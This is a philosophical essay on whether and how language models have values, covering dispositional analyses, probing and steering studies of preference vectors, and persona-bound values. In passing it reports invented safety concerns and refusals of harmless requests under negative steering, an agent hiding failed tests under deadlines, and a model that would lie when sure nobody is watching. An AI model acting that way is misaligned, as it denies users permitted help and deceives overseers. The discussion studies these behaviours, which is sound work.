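### Finks, masks and mimics

All of this depends on what it means to say that a model *would* do something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed the simple conditional analysis:

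x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s.

On this analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break when struck, and a model is disposed to flatter if and only if it would flatter someone who showed it a bad poem.

C. B. Martin found the best-known problem with the analysis, which involves devices called finks. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) gives a version in which a sorcerer resolves to protect a fragile glass by casting a spell to toughen it the moment anything strikes it. Until then he leaves it alone, so it is just as fragile as every other glass from the same production line, yet it would not break if struck. A company could do something similar with a language model by running software that detects requests to deceive someone and quickly loads altered weights that make the model refuse. The original model would be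 disposed to deceive, but any attempt to test this would remove the disposition.

A mask blocks a disposition's effect but leaves the disposition in place. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material does not break when struck, though the packing has not changed the glass. A system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's text, can act as a mask. A model that tends to flatter may follow a system prompt's instruction to criticise a poem bluntly, then flatter again once the developer deletes the prompt.

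A mimic produces a disposition's usual effect in something that lacks the disposition. In Lewis's example, someone who hates styrofoam hears a styrofoam dish being struck, and comes and tears it apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a model with no concern for honesty could seem honest if its developer ran every answer through a fact-checker that corrected any falsehoods.

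Lewis repairs the analysis by requiring a basis that belongs to the thing itself. Simplified a little, his version is:

x is disposed to give r to s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B together would cause x to give r.

This deals with finks, because the sorcerer's glass would break if it kept its molecular structure, and the model would deceive if it kept its original weights. The word "intrinsic" matters too, because it excludes cases where the disposition belongs to something else. Lewis describes Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother is neither weak nor a pacifist. People who pick on Willie get hurt, but because of his brother's disposition, not his own. In the same way, the fact-checked model may be part of a reliable product without being reliable itself.

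The repair alone still counts the styrofoam dish as fragile, because the dish's structure helps cause the sound that brings the man running to tear it up. Lewis adds that fragile things break by a certain direct and standard process, and being torn up by the man doesn't count. An account of honesty could similarly require a model's true statements to come from its own processing and not from someone else's corrections.

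Masks are also still counterexamples to the repaired analysis, since a packed glass keeps its structure but doesn't break when struck. Lewis answers by stating the stimulus more carefully, so that the glass is disposed to break if struck without packing. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, argues that this cannot work in general. Suppose we define a poison as something that kills when taken without any antidote to any poison. A man takes dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic, and then dies of a cobra bite, because dimercaprol does nothing against snake venom. The revised disposition can't explain his death, because he had taken an antidote to some poison. A disposition to flatter would have the same problem if we defined it as flattering when given no instruction that would stop at least one model from flattering, since some models will flatter despite instructions that stop others.

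Whether a system prompt masks a model's tendency to flatter also depends on what x is. If x is the weights, the prompt only keeps the tendency from showing, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. But the model keeps activations from the prompt in its cache, so if x is the weights and cache together, the prompt changes x itself. The tendency is then gone until someone removes the prompt, much as annealing makes a new glass joint less fragile.

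Written reasoning makes it even harder to tell finkish dispositions from masked ones. Bird imagines an irascible man who regards anger as a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug whenever someone provokes him, his irascibility is finkish, but if he bites his tongue, he only masks it. A model that drafts a flattering reply and then writes itself a reminder to be frank seems to do a bit of both, because the reminder changes the cache but not the weights.

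Developers can also suppress a tendency by further training, which puts the suppression in the weights. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird reject the view that people have straightforward dispositions to follow a rule and that their own contrary dispositions merely mask these. They argue that some of the contrary dispositions are fairly permanent and intrinsic to the person. If that is right, a model trained not to explain how to make a poison has lost the simple disposition to explain it when asked, though it may still be disposed to explain it when the request is worded cleverly enough. Lewis, by contrast, allows that one glass can be disposed both to break if struck and not to break if struck. But he requires one of the two dispositions to be finkish, meaning that it would disappear when the glass was struck, and nothing in a model's frozen weights disappears when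 a request arrives.

### Which inputs count as normal

Schwitzgebel says the dispositions that make up a belief hold only when other things are equal. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous might keep quiet in front of a friend who has just bought a pair, and might even wear them to put off a suitor. Similarly, a model that values honesty can write a liar's lines in a play. Such behavior isn't evidence against the value, because we would expect it from someone who had the value.

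Other exceptions are harder to excuse because the verdict depends on which conditions count as normal. Suppose a coding agent says it would admit to failed tests in 99% of its questionnaire answers, but admits to them in 90% of ordinary jobs and 40% of jobs with a close deadline. If questionnaires or ordinary jobs are the normal conditions, the agent seems to value honesty about its work. If close deadlines are normal, as they are at many software companies, it hides failures more often than it admits them. If 60% of its jobs had close deadlines, it would admit to failures in 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60% of cases, which supports neither verdict very well.

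Recent research suggests that the choice of conditions matters in practice. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises the assumption that answers to described scenarios reveal how models tend to behave in deployment. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of the environment for 23 models and found that features with no strategic significance explained about as much of the models' unsanctioned behaviour as strategic ones did.

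People's ordinary use of glasses roughly settles which conditions are normal for a glass. Language models have no comparable environment. Few customers use a model without a system prompt, although that may look like the neutral condition. The conditions of deployment are more relevant, but they change whenever the developer finds new customers. If they defined what is normal, a model could gain or lose a value without any change in its weights.

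One solution is to name the conditions each time, saying that the agent values honesty in unhurried work but not under a deadline. Choi and Gundersen defend the simple conditional analysis this way. In their view, a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. The drawback is that a plain statement such as "this model values honesty" is incomplete without the conditions.

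### Whether attributing attitudes predicts behaviour

If attitudes are patterns of disposition, attributing one to a model should help predict what the model will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this for beliefs on nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three domains, asking the models to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

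Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three were about how likely something was, and 13 called for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. For one of the decisions, the model chose its own standard. The other 12 questions set the standard as a probability threshold, a bet, or how much worse one kind of error is than another. A bet that wins r points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the probability of illness is above 1/(r + 1). With r = 4, that is 20%, so a consistent decision-maker should treat the bet just like an instruction to screen when the probability of illness is above 20%.

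Smolin and Wilder assumed that the model had a single degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, about each case, and that for each decision

odds of choosing yes = k · (z / (1 − z))^β

where k and β are positive numbers fitted separately to each question. If k is 16 and β is 2, a model with z = 0.5 says yes with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. With z = 0.1 it says yes about 16% of the time, and with z = 0.2 exactly half the time, so its threshold is 20%.

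After fitting these numbers on some of the cases, they made predictions about new ones. They inferred z from a model's statements of likelihood and used it to predict the model's decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the statements. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Giving each case a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

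For the best models, the method still accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation when Smolin and Wilder applied it to a domain, or a way of setting the standard, that they had left out of the fitting. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was presented as a bet, although the stakes were the same. This inconsistency was largely absent in the strongest models.

In a further experiment, two of the models reasoned about each of 30 cases five times and then gave five probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a case's estimates depended on which piece of reasoning the model continued from. Dispositions that depend on the cache as well as the weights would produce this result.

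These experiments concern belief, and the researchers supplied the goal in 12 of the 13 decisions, so the results are weak evidence of what the models value. The remaining decision, which had no stated standard, is more suggestive. A model that recommends screening once the probability reaches 20% acts as if missing a case were four times as bad as an unnecessary test, since 0.8/0.2 = 4. A study of values could estimate many such trade-offs, fit one number to each outcome, and test whether those numbers predict choices that weren't used in the fitting.

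A similar study of values would be harder to run. Stated probabilities provide a natural reference point for measuring belief, but value has no equivalent unit. The researchers would also need to know the model's beliefs, or hold them fixed, before they could attribute its choices to its values. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

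### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a table in which programmers have written a sensible reply to every conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the next line. It would pass for an intelligent person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. If the programmers gave it the replies of an honest person, it would have an honest person's verbal dispositions, but it seems odd to say that the table values honesty.

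Some dispositionalists would accept this conclusion. Schwitzgebel says that, on behaviourist views, even a lump of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted like someone who did. A wide dispositionalist, unlike a narrow one, can reply that the table presumably has no experiences and so lacks part of the pattern.

A better reply is that if a value has to explain choices in unlike situations, the table arguably has none. Its refusal to write a fake review and its frank remark to the novelist are separate entries, and someone could change one without affecting the other. Both reflect the programmers' honesty, but nothing in the machine connects them. However, this reply makes having a value depend partly on how a system works inside, which superficialists deny.

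Language models are not tables of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts 100 tokens long, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A model that responds sensibly to new text must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, though it may have memorised some replies. But this doesn't show that one underlying structure produces all of its honest choices.

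### Rival attributions that fit the same behaviour

Quine and Davidson both argued that a person's behaviour can fit more than one account of what they mean and believe. The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* extends this worry to AI, suggesting that incompatible sets of attitudes might fit an agent equally well even if we assume it is rational. If so, a log of the agent's attitudes would partly reflect the choices of whoever compiled it.

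Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the probability of harm multiplied by the badness of the harm exceeds the benefit, which is 1. It would refuse if it thought the harm had a badness of 10 and a probability of 0.2, or a badness of 4 and a probability of 0.5, because the product is 2 in both cases. We can't tell from the refusal alone whether the model cares a great deal about harm or is just pessimistic about how likely it is.

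Further tests can tell the two models apart. If the user convinces the model that the probability is really 0.2, the product stays at 2 for the model that cares more about harm, which refuses again, but falls to 0.8 for the pessimist, which agrees to help. Stalnaker's definitions allow for this difference because they concern everything a system is disposed to do.

Some rival accounts of a model's values might fit the results of every possible test. A dispositionalist can say that these accounts describe one pattern in different terms, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe one temperature. That is plausible when the accounts differ only in that one adds 10 to every utility. It is much less plausible when the model is trying to help people according to one account, and trying to harm them but systematically wrong about how according to the other. To exclude the second account, we have to assume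 that the model's beliefs are mostly sensible, and such assumptions do need a defence, as claimed in the abstract.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody can run every test. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a system's behavior under sampled conditions does not determine which dispositions produced it. A model that values honesty and a model that only wants to avoid being caught may both tell the truth in every evaluation. Their dispositions differ because the second model would lie if it were sure nobody could find out, but it is hard to convince a model that nobody is watching while recording what it does. The paper recommends intervening on the internal representations that might be responsible for the behavior and tracing the effects, and a dispositionalist has good reason to want the results.

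## The case for values as states active in a forward pass

Intervening on a model's representations only makes sense if the model's internal states at the moment of choice affect what it does. Representationalists build a theory of values on that assumption. When a model refuses to write a fake restaurant review, whatever causes the refusal must be present when the model computes it. The model's tendency to refuse other fake reviews next week is not an event in that computation. If the model refuses because it values honesty, the argument goes, then its valuing honesty must be an internal state that represents the review as bad because it is dishonest and pushes the output towards refusal.

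The weights were present too, but the same weights would have produced a review if the user had eaten at the restaurant, so they can't explain on their own why the model refused one request and would have granted the other. A dispositionalist can answer that the requests were different, and that a disposition and a stimulus together explain the refusal, just as fragility and a blow explain why a glass broke. This explanation leaves out what happened between the request and the refusal, which is what representationalists want to know.

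The argument for occurrent values has a gap, however. It shows that something in the activations led to the refusal, but not that this was a representation of value. Perhaps "five stars" and "I haven't been there yet" each made a refusal slightly more likely, along with a dozen other unrelated features. The model would then have no occurrent value of honesty, even if it refused reliably. Researchers need experiments to test whether a single state causes the refusals, and a standard for recognising such a state.

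### Conditions for a representation of value

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) accept that on many theories a belief needs no internal representation of truth, but they recommend looking for one in language models for two reasons. Researchers can read and alter every activation, and it is hard to elicit beliefs by offering bets to a system that can't spend its winnings. The second reason is now somewhat weaker, since Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models treat bets much like other decisions with the same stakes. The first still holds. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model that interviews job applicants rejects someone because of race and then writes a respectable justification, so only its internal states would reveal the real reason.

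They set four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a degree. The first is accuracy. What a probe reads from the representation should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Values have no facts to match in this way, so the nearest counterpart is agreement with the model's choices, including choices among options the probe has never seen.

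A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence in either case. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A probe for value could similarly detect some other feature that the preferred options share, such as being about mathematics.

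Under the second condition, coherence, a representation that gives high confidence to "Paris is in France" must give low confidence to its negation and treat rewordings alike. A coherent representation of value would not rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, and it would score "admit the mistake" and "own up to the error" about equally. Coherence also requires the representation to work for combinations of sentences, where the analogy between truth and value is looser. The truth of "A and B" follows from the truth of A and the truth of B, but no similar rule determines how good two things are together, since someone can like both ice cream and pickles and still dislike the combination.

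Uniformity means that the same decoding method works in every domain, for the locations of cities as well as the sizes of numbers. If a model values honesty, the same kind of state should appear when it reviews code and when it criticises a poem. If two unrelated states were responsible, the representationalist could not say that one value explained both choices. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity for truth from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true statements from false ones can differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

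The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation in the way appropriate to a belief. This is hard to test, because an honest model and a deceitful one would both benefit from accurate beliefs but would say different things. The counterpart for values is easier to test. If a researcher makes an option seem better to the model, the model should choose it more often, whatever the option is.

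### A direction that predicts and controls choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, searched for a state of this kind. They call a representation evaluative if it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. A model that represents an ice cream as good represents it evaluatively, while a model that represents it as cold only describes it. They set three tests for an evaluative representation:

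1. It predicts the model's preferences, even for new tasks and in new contexts.
2. If the model comes to evaluate a task differently, the representation responds to that task differently too.
3. Steering along it alters the model's choices.

The first test covers much of accuracy and uniformity, and the third tests for use. The small network that judged a bad poem shows why the second test is needed. In an ordinary conversation, the network chooses frank criticism, and the activation h, which records how honest an option is, predicts that choice. After a request for flattery, h is still 1 for frank criticism, but the network chooses empty praise. The score u falls from 2 to −1 and still predicts the choice. An experimenter would need to change the context to find out that only u is evaluative.

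The researchers used 6,000 tasks from collections that included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They offered pairs of tasks to two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, let each model choose which task to complete, and fitted a utility to each task based on its choices. They then trained a linear probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict a task's utility from the activations at the token that ends the user's message. They call the probe's coefficients the preference vector, and use it both to read the activations and to steer them.

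On tasks that the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic, such as coding, out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. They also trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a text into a vector summarising its content. The probes on the models' own activations did better, by a wider margin on unseen topics. The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, although the researchers had trained it only on choices between tasks.

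For the second test, the researchers added instructions such as "You adore cheese" and compared the shifts in the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks with the shifts in the model's choices. The two correlated at about 0.95. For tasks that combined a liked subject with a disliked one, such as a maths problem about cheese, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.88 in two designs. In another experiment, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that it described a dislike of some subject instead of a fascination with it. Out of 50 tasks, the one that matched the changed sentence had the largest shift in score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

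The most striking change came from an "evil" persona. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, filled in the model's turn with a compliant answer to each, and read the probe at the end of that answer. For Gemma, the table gives the average score for the harmful versions minus the average for the harmless ones.

| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
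|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, Gemma's activations scored the harmful material higher, while the encoder still scored it lower. The encoder did respond to some instructions, since its scores for true and false statements reversed when the prompt told the model to lie. Another persona, Aura, which the prompt described as having an inner life, narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless material without reversing it, so adding a persona is not enough to cause the reversal.

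However, the gap reversed only in Gemma, and only at the end of the model's turn. At the end of the user's turn in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, it shrank towards zero without changing sign. At the end of the user's turn, the encoder separated harmful from harmless requests better than the preference vector did.

In the steering test, the researchers added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. The change was at most 6% of the average size of Gemma's activations at that layer. The probability that Gemma chose the task they were steering moved from about 0.01 at one extreme to about 0.99 at the other, and the effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other was not. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. In Qwen, the preference vector did not produce a comparable shift with any method they tried.

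Gemma passes all three tests and Qwen passes two. Even in Gemma, it is uncertain how much the preference vector contributes to choices when nobody is steering. Williams (2026) notes in *Do bots feel bad?* that removing the vector's direction from the activations left the model's natural choices essentially unchanged. Steering with the vector can change choices, but that doesn't show that the model uses it to choose when unsteered. Other directions may compensate when this one is removed, since Gilg and colleagues found several perpendicular directions that also track the model's preferences. In that case evaluative states could still cause the choices, but this would not show that this particular state caused any of them, which the representationalist's explanation of a choice requires.

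The vector affects open-ended conversations as well as choices between tasks. In these conversations, steering Gemma in the negative direction made it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. Steering it in the positive direction made it turn down work as beneath it and rate its willingness to help at 12 out of 10. Positive steering also raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. The vector therefore seems to carry something like a general attitude towards the matter at hand rather than a specific value such as honesty.

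### The same direction in other personas

Gilg and colleagues also asked whether each persona has its own representation of what it prefers. They tested seven personas, the default assistant and six created with prompts, including a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist and the evil persona. If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, it should predict another persona's utilities no better than the assistant's own utilities do. The assistant's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the evil persona's, while the probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with them. When the researchers trained a probe on each persona and tested it on every other, all 42 combinations beat the corresponding baseline.

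These personas therefore share some information about preferences, but a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. Steering transferred much better. Across the six prompted personas, pushing along the assistant's preference vector moved the probability of choosing a task from about 0.05 to about 0.95 on average, and it could make even the evil persona choose the helpful task. The effect of the push also depends on which character is active. In open-ended conversation, it seemed to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but it had no measurable effect on how evil the default assistant was.

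Results were mixed for characters trained into the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model beat the baseline for all eleven fine-tuned characters tested. In Qwen-3.5-122B, probes essentially did not transfer in either direction between the default assistant and a fine-tuned sadist. Gilg and colleagues suggest that small models may compress different personas' preferences into one shared space, while larger models represent them separately. Separate representations would also be a problem for anyone who trains a probe on one persona and uses it to monitor another.

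### Conflicts between named values

Honesty is a clearer example of a value than a taste for mathematics problems. It is one of the ten values named in *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026), which studies requests that bring two of them into conflict. For example, a user who has never been to a cousin's café asks for a glowing five-star review of it, which sets honesty against helpfulness. The system prompt usually stated which value should take priority. Another AI model, Kimi K2.6, scored from 0 to 100 how well each response preserved each of the two values, and Che and Wu tried to predict the difference between the scores.

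They wanted to know whether a model handles different conflicts in a common way. They first fitted a direction in the activations to each pair of values, and then looked for a single axis that these directions shared. Each value received a number λ, called its loading. If z is the model's current position on the shared axis, the predicted margin of value i over value j is

m = (λᵢ − λⱼ) z

Suppose the loadings are 0.3 for honesty, 0.2 for privacy and −0.5 for helpfulness, and z is 2 for some request. The margin is then 1.6 for honesty over helpfulness and 1.4 for privacy over helpfulness. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.2 for honesty over privacy, so the method predicts a margin for that pair without any examples of it.

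The method predicted unseen pairs moderately well. In five models, it had an average chance of between 0.69 and 0.81 of correctly ranking a response favouring one value above a response favouring the other, where guessing would give 0.5. It did best when one of the values was helpfulness or autonomy, and worse when both were protective, such as fairness and privacy. This test used activations from the whole response. In a separate test, Che and Wu used examples from the pair in question and activations from before the model had written anything. The scores were 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier given only the words. The second result matters more for the occurrent view, because a state that causes a choice has to exist before the choice is made.

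They also steered one model, Qwen2.5-7B, along directions built without examples from the target pair. Judged outcomes moved the intended way for all eight pairs they tested. The average swing was 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random directions.

With only one axis, though, the active state is the single number z, and the ten values differ only in their fixed loadings. Steering with a direction from the wrong pair usually worked too, giving a swing of more than 10 points in 86% of these comparisons. This looks more like one general leaning, towards protecting people or giving them what they ask for, than like ten occurrent values. The leaning is more than a readiness to refuse, because most of the predictive signal remained after the researchers removed a direction associated with refusals. Che and Wu say that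 further causal tests are needed to identify the mechanism the model normally uses.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, report even larger effects of intervention, but their evidence is weaker. GYROval is a benchmark of 224 scenarios, each with two legitimate options that differ in being more sacred or more secular, or more obedient or more "emancipative", meaning favourable to individual choice and equality. For each of four open-weight models, the researchers trained probes on 120 of the scenarios to predict which option the model would choose. The probes were right 68.3% to 96.7% of the time and always beat guessing the model's more common answer, though some margins were small. The 96.7% was for a model that gave the same kind of answer 90% of the time. Adding the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer reversed 50% to 100% of the choices.

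Such a reversal could reflect the order of the options rather than values. In the scenarios that Didenko and colleagues could classify by their wording, the secular or emancipative option came second 91.5% of the time. A direction that separates secular from sacred answers may therefore largely separate "Option 2" from "Option 1". The researchers set aside 40 control scenarios but did not use them to check whether the intervention was specific to values.

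In three of the four models, the intervention was also strongest at the embedding layer, before self-attention has combined any words. Didenko and colleagues take this to mean that the signal is already present there. If so, it comes from the vocabulary, since the model cannot yet have evaluated the scenario.

### How much comes from the words

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, raises this worry about vocabulary for probes in general. Researchers had decoded places, dates, pain and emotions from language models' activations, and Barenholtz repeated these four analyses with static word embeddings instead. A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector, based on which other words tend to appear near it, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented a sentence by the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word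 order.

This crude method recovered much of what the original studies found. It distinguished sentences about pain from closely matched controls with a score of 0.85 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The language models had scored 0.91 to 1.00. It also picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion. A story about grief shares vocabulary with other stories about grief, even if the word "grief" never appears.

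The language models still located places more precisely than the static vectors, and they clearly separated pain from intense positive experiences, which the static vectors did only weakly. Barenholtz tested only what can be decoded, not causal effects, so these results do not undermine the evidence from steering.

The text encoder that Gilg and colleagues used is a tougher comparison than static vectors in that it accounts for word order and context. The preference vector outperformed it, which is good evidence that the vector reflects more than the average vocabulary of a task. But they acknowledge that the encoder may also represent some evaluation, so the comparison does not cleanly separate evaluation from description.

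The second test gives a better answer to Barenholtz, since a little algebra shows what averaged word vectors could never do. Suppose a persona prompt has 60 words and each of two tasks has 20. A linear probe on the averages scores a task at

(60P + 20T) / 80

where P is the average contribution of the prompt's words and T that of the task's. (A constant would cancel in any comparison.) The difference between the two tasks' scores is (T₁ − T₂)/4. Adding the prompt shrinks the original difference to a quarter but cannot reverse it. The reversal under the evil persona in Gemma therefore needs something more than word averages. So does the effect of "You adore cheese", because on this formula the prompt's words would contribute the same amount to the score of every 20-word task, whether or not it involved cheese.

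The same calculation gives weaker support to the other results for the evil persona. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's turn in Gemma, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed without reversing, which is what averaging would produce. Che and Wu's comparison with a classifier that sees only the words addresses the objection fairly directly, at least for readings taken before the response. Didenko and colleagues compared their probes only with guessing the more common answer, so the objection applies fully to their results.

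### Good by whose lights

A model can represent something as good without valuing it. Williams distinguishes several states that experiments on language models tend to conflate. Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state, such as the unpleasantness of a stubbed toe. A desire motivates someone to bring something about, whether or not they enjoy it. An addict, for example, can crave a drug and hardly enjoy it. Beliefs about value differ from both, since people can believe that gold is valuable without wanting it, or that a friend is miserable without being miserable themselves.

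Williams considers the steering results in Gemma the strongest evidence so far that a language model compares options on something like a common scale that drives its choices. Such a scale need not involve valence, just as a chess player can keep track of who is winning without feeling much about it. A lack of valence would not count against occurrent values, which need not feel like anything.

A more serious problem is that a belief about value could pass all three tests. An actor who plays a villain has to keep track of what the villain wants, and this guides what the actor does on stage, though the actor doesn't want it. Gemma might similarly represent harmful tasks as ones that its evil character would enjoy. That representation would predict Gemma's choices and change with the persona, and steering with it would alter the choices.

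Gilg and colleagues argue against a related suspicion, that the vector only measures compliance with the persona prompt. They point out that steering can make the evil persona choose a helpful task, against its instructions. This is a good reply to that suspicion, but not to the one about beliefs, because an actor convinced that the villain secretly loved helping children with their homework would play the villain that way.

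One could test for a difference by telling the model about somebody else's tastes. Suppose a user mentions that her sister adores cheese, and this does not change which tasks the model picks. If the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks rise anyway, the direction tracks preferences in general, including other people's. If the scores do not change, the direction more plausibly tracks the preferences behind the model's own choices. There is already some evidence of the first pattern for emotions. Williams describes a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model used the same representations for the assistant's emotions as for those of users and characters in stories.

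Still, believing that gold is valuable affects someone's choices only if they care about valuable things. If raising a state along one scale makes a model choose an option under every persona, then the state functions as a preference, whatever else it represents. The experiments support that description for Gemma, but they don't establish whether the preference belongs to the model or to the character it is producing.

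### What makes an active state a value

The activations from one forward pass do not, on their own, show which direction represents the model's preference. They are a list of thousands of numbers, and a researcher can compute a score from them along any direction. Gilg and colleagues found a preference direction by using the choices the model made between thousands of tasks. A high score along that direction counts as a preference for the current task only because high scores go with favoured tasks on other inputs, and because changing the score would change the choice. Both reasons concern what the model does, or would do, in other circumstances, so the occurrent view relies on dispositions to identify which active states are values.

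A representationalist can reply that the same is true of a thermometer. The mercury's current height means 20 degrees only because of where the mercury would stand at other temperatures, but that height is still a present state with present effects. Similarly, an active state in a network can cause a choice even if it counts as a value only because of a wider pattern. This is a good reply, but it implies that a single forward pass, considered alone, can't determine what a model values.

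It also raises again the question of which inputs count as normal. Gilg and colleagues repeated their analysis five times, leaving out one source of tasks each time. The new preference vectors pointed in broadly the same direction as the original, which would be very unlikely by chance in a space of thousands of dimensions. But the vector computed without the tasks from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, was about 45 degrees away from the original. The active state that a researcher identifies as the model's preference therefore depends partly on which tasks the researcher includes.

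## The case for values that belong to a persona or a conversation

Dispositionalists and representationalists disagree about what a value is, but both usually assume that the network has it. On a third view, a value such as honesty belongs to the character a user talks to, or to the particular conversation in which that character appears, and not to the network that produces them.

Characters and conversations are different candidates for what the values belong to. One conversation can contain several characters, as when a user asks the assistant to play a villain and later tells it to stop. The same assistant character can also appear in millions of conversations.

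### A separate agent for each session

Small changes in wording can greatly alter a language model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that language models have desires. In response, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, if a user asks GPT-4 for poems on Monday and starts a new conversation on Tuesday to play chess, Tuesday's agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry.

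They also offer the opposite answer, that the model has one stable goal in every session, such as pleasing the user. Contradictions between sessions would then be a sign that the model sometimes lies, not that it has no beliefs.

A change of task within a session would help decide between these answers. Suppose the user interrupts the chess game to ask for a sonnet. The model will almost certainly write one, although an agent that only wanted to win at chess would have no reason to. Either a new agent has appeared mid-session, or the agent had a more general aim all along, such as doing what the user asks. The second explanation is simpler, and Monday's agent would have had the same aim. But an aim as general as pleasing the user could explain almost anything a model does, unless it also rules out some behavior, such as telling users unwelcome truths.

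Session-bound agents are more plausible when the conversation has changed what the model would do, as when the small network starts to favour empty praise after a request for flattery.

### Threads and quasi-desires

Chalmers describes the bearer more exactly in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that we talk to "quasi-agents", virtual entities bound to the memory thread of a conversation, which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025) quotes his definitions in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. A system has a quasi-desire for something if an appropriate scheme of interpretation would count it as desiring that thing, given how it behaves. Some philosophers think that this is all a desire is. Chalmers leaves the question open, so people who deny that models have desires can still agree that they have quasi-desires. He admits that even simple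 systems have quasi-desires. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-desire to cover the whole apartment.

Chalmers identifies the interlocutor with the thread by ruling out the alternatives, as Congdon explains. The weights compute nothing on their own. The hardware is a poor candidate too, because providers run many conversations on the same chips and can move a conversation to other chips without the user noticing. A virtual instance, which is one running copy of a model that several machines may implement in turn, would survive those moves but not a change of model. Yet a provider can switch models halfway through a conversation without seeming to destroy the interlocutor.

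The remaining option is the thread, a series of instances in which the software passes each one's conversation history, including the latest message and reply, to its successor. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares a thread to an online shopping cart, which is real and persists even though machines around the world implement it.

Congdon objects that a single prompt telling a model to act as a villain can invert its quasi-beliefs, and doubts that something so easily displaced is a psychological state. But a state can be real even if it is easy to change. Closing a switch gives Stout's circuit a disposition to carry current, even though anyone can open the switch again.

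Prompting a model to play a villain raises a problem about what the values belong to. The software passes on the same conversation history before and after the prompt, so the thread continues while the values reverse. Either values belong to the thread, which has changed its values, or they belong to the persona, and one character has replaced another.

Congdon also thinks threads exist only on a very small scale, if at all. One could in principle alternate between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet from one token to the next, and Congdon expects the text would still be coherent. Each token would then come from the preceding text and the weights of the model that produced it. A unit that produces only one token is too small to have values, which have to persist, but the example shows that coherent text need not come from a single lasting source.

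### Characters as real patterns

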